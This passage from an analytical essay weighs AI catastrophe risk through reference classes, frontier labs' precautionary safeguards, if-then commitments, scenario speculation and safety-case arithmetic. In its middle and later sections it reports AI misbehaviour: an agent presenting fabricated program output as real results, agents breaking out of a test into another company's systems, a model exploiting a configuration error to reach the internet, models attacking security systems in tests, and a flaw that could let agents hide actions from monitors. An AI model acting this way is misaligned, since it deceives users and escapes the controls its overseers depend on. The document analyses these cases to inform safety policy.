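Guo and Lewis both judge AI by a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Guo uses earlier technologies, and Lewis uses earlier panics. People who are more worried often compare AI with the arrival of humans, who drove many other species to extinction.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several such classes to see what each implies about AI that surpasses people in every area. Four of them give a rough estimate of the chance of extinction over 50 years.

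| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species lost when a much more intelligent species arises | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The average for new species is more than 1,000 times the average for other proposed causes of extinction. Using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest values, lowers the new-species average from 6.7 percent to 0.5 percent.

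The estimate for earlier inventions shows how much depends on assumptions, because none of those inventions has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard prior under which, after n harmless inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

0.5 / (n + 1).

The two ends of the range correspond to about 7 and 81 past inventions, so the answer depends largely on how many inventions one counts as threatening. Another common prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, gives 1 / (n + 2), or roughly double. We cannot tell from the record which prior is right. Even if each threatening invention had carried a 5.5 percent risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1 percent chance of surviving all 81. The observer selection effect may make the record even weaker evidence.

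Depending on how he combines the classes, Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His estimates of the share of human resources that AI will control are much higher, from 5 to 60 percent. He calls the exercise rough and wants people to adjust the numbers in light of other arguments.

Critics object that each side will choose the reference class that suits it, which they call "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. This is a good defence of the method as a way to locate the disagreement, but the method does not settle it. Whether people compare AI to a species or to earlier inventions depends on whether they already assume it will act like a competitor or remain a tool. Evidence about how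 AI systems behave bears on that question more directly than another list of past cases.

Most of the classes do not support a chance of disaster above one half, but few make the risk negligible when the loss is human extinction. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution costing one 100,000th of the loss it would prevent would be worthwhile anywhere in Freitas-Groff's range, while one costing a hundredth of the loss would be worthwhile only in the upper part.

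### Capability and catastrophe

As with nanomachines, the chance that an AI capability arrives is separate from the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives. A surprise about what AI can do is, by itself, evidence only about the first. Suppose someone thought a certain hacking ability had a 50 percent chance of arriving and, if it arrived, a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 5 percent. If new tests raise the first number to 90 percent, the total rises to 9 percent. The person has good reason to be more worried, but the tests give no reason to change the 10 percent estimate.

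Most of the new evidence on hacking concerns the first number. OpenAI defined its levels of dangerous capability in 2023, well before its models came near the highest ones, and the 2026 results show that the concern was plausible. The second number depends on what attackers choose to do, how well organisations defend themselves and whether developers can control their systems. The July incident and the attacks on governments provide some evidence about these factors, and on balance it is worrying. But defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and nobody has measured whether the models will help attackers or defenders more.

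The lack of an AI catastrophe so far is not very reassuring either. Each year of running the Large Hadron Collider repeats much the same exposure, so a safe year is some evidence that the next will be safe. But a new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, in which case the safety of earlier models is little evidence that the new one is safe.

This record is consistent with Garfinkel's argument that most alarms would fade if people had full clarity, since tests of AI have so far provided much more clarity about capability than about harm. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that alarms reliably fade as people study them. The warning about GPT-2 faded, the warning about biology novices remains unconfirmed, and the estimates of hacking ability rose with almost every new measurement. Like the four longer histories, these cases cannot show what share of warnings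 will fade.

More reassuring evidence could still appear. A larger biology trial with current models might again find that they help novices little, and human defenders might stop the models that broke into Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute plans to isolate the network better and start some attempts from outside it, so its next results should at least show how much the setup error helped the models.

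## Acting on AI dangers that cannot be ruled out

AI companies often have to decide how to guard a new model before their tests are conclusive. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly capable models, Anthropic could require stricter safeguards without first proving that a model had a dangerous ability. As Anthropic explained in May 2025, these safeguards applied if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

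Suppose a test scores how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards are required at a threshold of 50, and a score can be wrong by 10 points in either direction. Under a precautionary rule, a model that scores 45 gets the safeguards because its true level might be 55, while a model that scores 30 does not. A company that waited for proof would leave the first model without safeguards until it scored above 60. The precautionary rule does give some models safeguards they don't need.

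### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard without knowing whether the model needed it. The company had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. But it expected that later models might, and it started preparing in advance, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

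The new safeguards against misuse covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate programs called classifiers checked users' requests and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably get past the safeguards. The Anthropic safeguards plan exempted some users from the classifiers.

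Over 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Two people had to approve any access to the weights, and Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave its systems. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second (both invented figures), copying them out would take about 28 hours, which would give security staff time to notice.

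Anthropic expected the safeguards to raise computing costs moderately and to block some requests wrongly. It could remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of changing an earlier commitment. One commenter wondered how treating a model as if it had reached the threshold differed from saying that it had.

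OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run programs. The company's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but applied the safeguards for High models anyway.

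The test results were mixed. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the model did better than earlier models but worse than the median scientist with a doctorate, who scored 42 percent. It answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, while o3, an earlier model, averaged 1.5. When it could not run a protein-design program, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real results. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but some of its mistakes could have delayed a semi-experienced user by months.

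OpenAI's main reason for the rating was that small improvements add up. Suppose each new model scores 3 points higher than the last, and the test cannot detect differences smaller than 5 points. Comparing each model with the one before it would reveal no change, but the fifth model would score 12 points higher than the first. A developer therefore has to compare each model with a fixed threshold as well as with the one before it.

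Fortune (2025) reported that the model refused requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and that other systems flagged suspicious requests for experts to review. OpenAI later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating for the same reason. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. A critic writes in *ChatGPT Agent* that the required security standard is so vague that outsiders could not disprove a claim to have met it.

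Neither decision has a clear verdict, because the trial with biology novices was too small to show whether the safeguards were needed.

### Astra becomes a Critical model

OpenAI's rule had a faster test in August 2026. The framework's top rating for hacking, "Critical", applies to a model that can do either of two things without step-by-step human help:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them;
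- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this rating for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended automatic monitoring to every use in which Astra could take actions.

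By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, the company made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

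The Critical rating affected customers as well as OpenAI's own researchers. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests. In the company's tests, it refused 91.5 percent of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors could also stop the model during a task, and OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

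The early precautions were justified as far as capability was concerned, and waiting for the final rating would have meant 25 more days of work under weaker controls. OpenAI made the rating itself, but the later results on the Zero Energy network are consistent with it.

### Commitments that depend on a trigger

Rules of this kind are called if-then commitments. In the general form described by Karnofsky (2024), if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment if necessary. One possible trigger is the ability to advise a terrorist on biological weapons as well as a human expert could.

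Karnofsky's main paper on the idea, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), points out that people can accept such a commitment without agreeing that the danger is close. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away should expect the promise to impose little burden until then. By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced plans for something similar. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommends publishing imperfect practices early and improving them through use, as companies do with their products.

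A company can only set triggers for dangers it foresees. OpenAI had written a threshold for hacking ability years before Astra reached it. But in July 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, its agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. At the time, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest, but not all the training and testing in which models used tools. It later acknowledged that it needed to go beyond the existing framework.

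*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers ask what commitments they would have written a few years ago and honour those now. The post suggests that in 2020 they would have promised to pause if an AI appeared to deceive people, and argues that an AI has since appeared to do so. The exercise helps counter the habit of accepting each new warning sign as normal. It is weak as a rule, because nobody agreed to the terms and people can invent past promises that support what they already want. It also works only after the unforeseen event has happened.

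A company can also change a commitment before it becomes hard to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for this change is that if one developer stops and equally advanced rivals continue, the danger may remain while the more careful company loses influence. But several companies could each be waiting for a lead that none of them has, so a promise to pause with this condition is least likely to apply when competition is closest.

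### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the pause to the July incident and the early evidence about Astra. For two weeks, the company stopped using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, to train its latest models intended for release. It paused its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, when some smaller experiments were still on hold.

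The company used the time to separate risky work from the internet, remove shared services that might be vulnerable, and extend its monitoring. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Staff were to receive an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. They were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A real breach could therefore continue for about an hour, and because software can act within seconds, isolation has to limit the damage during that time.

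The new controls were meant to prevent a single failure from giving a model unauthorised access to the internet. In September, however, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed before training resumed on 1 October. They also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use.

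On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

The pauses were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end them. They were still useful because the company fixed real faults while less training was under way. They did not stop progress, and by December OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

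### Dark speculation

Setting better triggers requires imagining more of what could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular procedure for this. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Writing a new scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and someone can then estimate its probability.

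Carpenter and colleagues follow the example of an exercise in American terrorism insurance. The US Treasury gives insurers a detailed scenario, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and asks how much they would lose. No such attack has happened, but the scenario describes the location, the size of the bomb and the wind precisely enough for insurers to work out which buildings and businesses it would affect. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues sketch a scenario in which a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

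In their procedure, one group writes a scenario and sends it to experienced underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The organisers combine these estimates with those for observed events, publish the result and start another round.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to control fear. A writer has to make a catastrophe vivid, which can make it seem more probable than it is. Underwriters who did not write the story can more easily conclude that the catastrophe would almost never happen. The separation works only if the underwriters are calmer or better informed than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues show that if both groups overestimate the danger, the procedure can lead a regulator to impose an unnecessary ban that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided.

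### What the loss model adds

The mathematics treats catastrophes as sudden losses that arrive at random. If type k happens λₖ times a year on average and costs ξₖ each time, the expected yearly loss is the sum over all types of

λₖ × ξₖ.

In an invented example, an observed kind of AI accident happens once every two years and costs $20 million, which adds $10 million a year to expected losses. Underwriters think an imagined kind would happen once a century and cost $5 billion, which adds $50 million a year. The total is $60 million a year.

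Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who does no organised speculation and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. That analyst's error, measured against the underwriters' estimate, is

(π − 1) × λ × ξ.

If π is 0.2, the error is −$40 million, and the analyst reports a total of $20 million. The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary. Even if every imagined accident cost exactly $5 billion, these accidents' contribution to yearly losses would have a standard deviation of about $500 million, ten times its average.

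The paper also shows that speculation helps most at the beginning and when ordinary analysts are slow to notice new dangers by themselves, and that another round is worth paying for as long as it costs less than the value it adds. That value can come from better estimates, ideas for prevention and the option of acting later.

These results depend heavily on the underwriters' estimate. The formula treats that estimate as the truth when it measures the other analyst's error, so an analyst who sees only part of the risk the underwriters imagined will always appear to underestimate it. Suppose the $5 billion accident would really happen once in 1,000 years. The true total would be $15 million, and the analyst's $20 million would be much closer than the underwriters' $60 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that they average out to zero, which nobody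 can check for events that have never happened.

The analysis also leaves out gradual harms. The model assumes that the average loss is finite, which excludes the heaviest tails, and that one catastrophe does not make another more likely. But attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new method, and a failed power grid can disrupt transport and finance. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and think their main conclusion would hold in a more complicated model. They also warn that attackers could learn from published scenarios, and that a misaligned AI could use them to choose actions that nobody is watching for.

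The procedure cannot estimate the danger from scenarios nobody has imagined. After 50 scenarios, the organisers know more about those 50 and may wrongly believe they have covered most of the danger. Robust decision making has the same limit. The better argument for dark speculation is that a good scenario contains a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway story, a suspicious request to the model could prompt the authorities to check laboratories for the necessary materials. That request can become the trigger for an if-then commitment, even if the underwriters' probability is badly wrong.

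### Testing a safety case

Once a company has chosen its safeguards, it needs to show that they are enough. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A simplified safety case for releasing Astra could combine several of OpenAI's published claims: the model refuses most harmful requests, other systems catch many of those it accepts, and monitors stop it if it acts without permission.

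The model accepted 8.5 percent of the disguised hacking requests in OpenAI's tests. Suppose a second safeguard misses 5 percent of what the model accepts, and a third misses 10 percent of what remains (both invented figures). If the safeguards fail independently, the share of requests that get past all three is

0.085 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.000425,

or about one in 2,400. Now suppose that 1 percent of requests use a trick that defeats all three safeguards together. The share rises to about one in 96. None of the individual tests needs to be wrong for this to happen. The mistake is in the assumption that connects them.

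The evidence about the model's own behaviour has gaps too. OpenAI tempted its models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but if there were 100 tests (another invented number), seeing no attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Astra might also behave differently in situations unlike the tests.

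The formula for flawed arguments combines such doubts with the estimated risk. Let X be a catastrophic cyberattack that results from the release within a year, and let A mean that the safety case is sound. The following numbers are all invented:

- P(X|A), the risk if the case is sound, is one in 100,000;
- P(not A), the chance that the case is flawed, is 10 percent;
- P(X|not A), the risk if it is flawed, is 1 percent.

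Then

P(X) = 0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001.

The overall risk is about one in 1,000, which is 100 times the figure in the safety case. Over 99 percent of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Allowing for a possible flaw in the safety case could change the decision. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and another month of outside testing would cost $20 million and halve the risk. If the company relies on the safety case alone, it would expect the testing to prevent an average loss of only $500,000. Including the possible flaw raises that figure to about $50 million, so the company should wait.

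The formula also shows which improvements matter. Halving the risk estimated in the safety case would reduce the total by less than half a percent. If outside reviewers lowered the chance of a flaw from 10 to 2 percent, the total would fall to about one in 4,800. A backup that still worked when the main argument failed could help even more. If it cut the risk given a flaw from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the total would fall to about one in 9,200, even with the chance of a flaw still at 10 percent.

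As with the colliders, the answer depends on the guess for P(X|not A). With these figures, the flaw accounts for most of the total only if that guess is above about one in 11,000. The September incident and the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found are good reasons to take the chance of a flaw in OpenAI's controls seriously, but they concern its internal systems and don't provide a number for the public release.

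### Resilience or restriction

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, and it may be too late to prevent harm. The report recommends no particular policy, but it notes that the dilemma may be easier to manage with rules that take effect when new evidence appears, or that require developers to show that a model is safe before release.

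According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, governments should regulate before harm occurs, and if-then commitments would let them do so while still basing each measure on evidence. The rule is set in advance but takes effect only when its condition is met.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restrictive precautions. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and consider estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe too unreliable to justify drastic measures. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its cause. This includes stronger defences against hacking, accident reporting, whistleblower protection and research that reduces the uncertainty. They would also place many defences outside the model. For example, an AI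 system asked to write a marketing email cannot tell whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud.

Their argument about the downsides of early action is strongest against broad limits on who may develop or use AI, because these would sacrifice many benefits to prevent a harm of unknown probability. Supporters of early action can reply that the companies' safeguards have been much narrower. ASL-3 restricted help with a few kinds of weapon, and most users would never notice. Astra's safeguards are harder to defend as narrow because they also hinder people who protect computer systems.

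The two sides worry about different irreversible mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions adopted in alarm would make society less able to adapt if the fear behind them proved wrong. This concern applies less to Anthropic's decision about Opus 4, since the company could withdraw the safeguards. A licensing system with its own staff and favoured companies would be harder to undo. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, or reverse a pandemic, whereas a developer that delays a release can usually still go ahead with it later.

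Restrictions also concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if only a few companies may build or hold the most capable models, a failure at one can affect everyone and fewer people can look for faults. When OpenAI let only selected testers use Astra's full hacking abilities, for example, a private company chose which defenders got the better tool. The counterargument is that open access would have given attackers the same tool before most organisations could repair their systems. Outside reviewers and public rules for granting access would reduce the company's power without removing the safeguard, though a government that controlled access could also abuse that control.

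Resilience is the better general policy for harms that arrive gradually or stay small enough to repair, and measures such as accident reporting are useful on either view. Resilience is much less adequate when the first failure could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will produce such a failure without earlier warning, because organisations take time to adopt new technology and give it control over important systems. That is a reasonable expectation for ordinary business use, but it is less reassuring about hacking, because nobody chose to give the agents in the July incident the access they gained.
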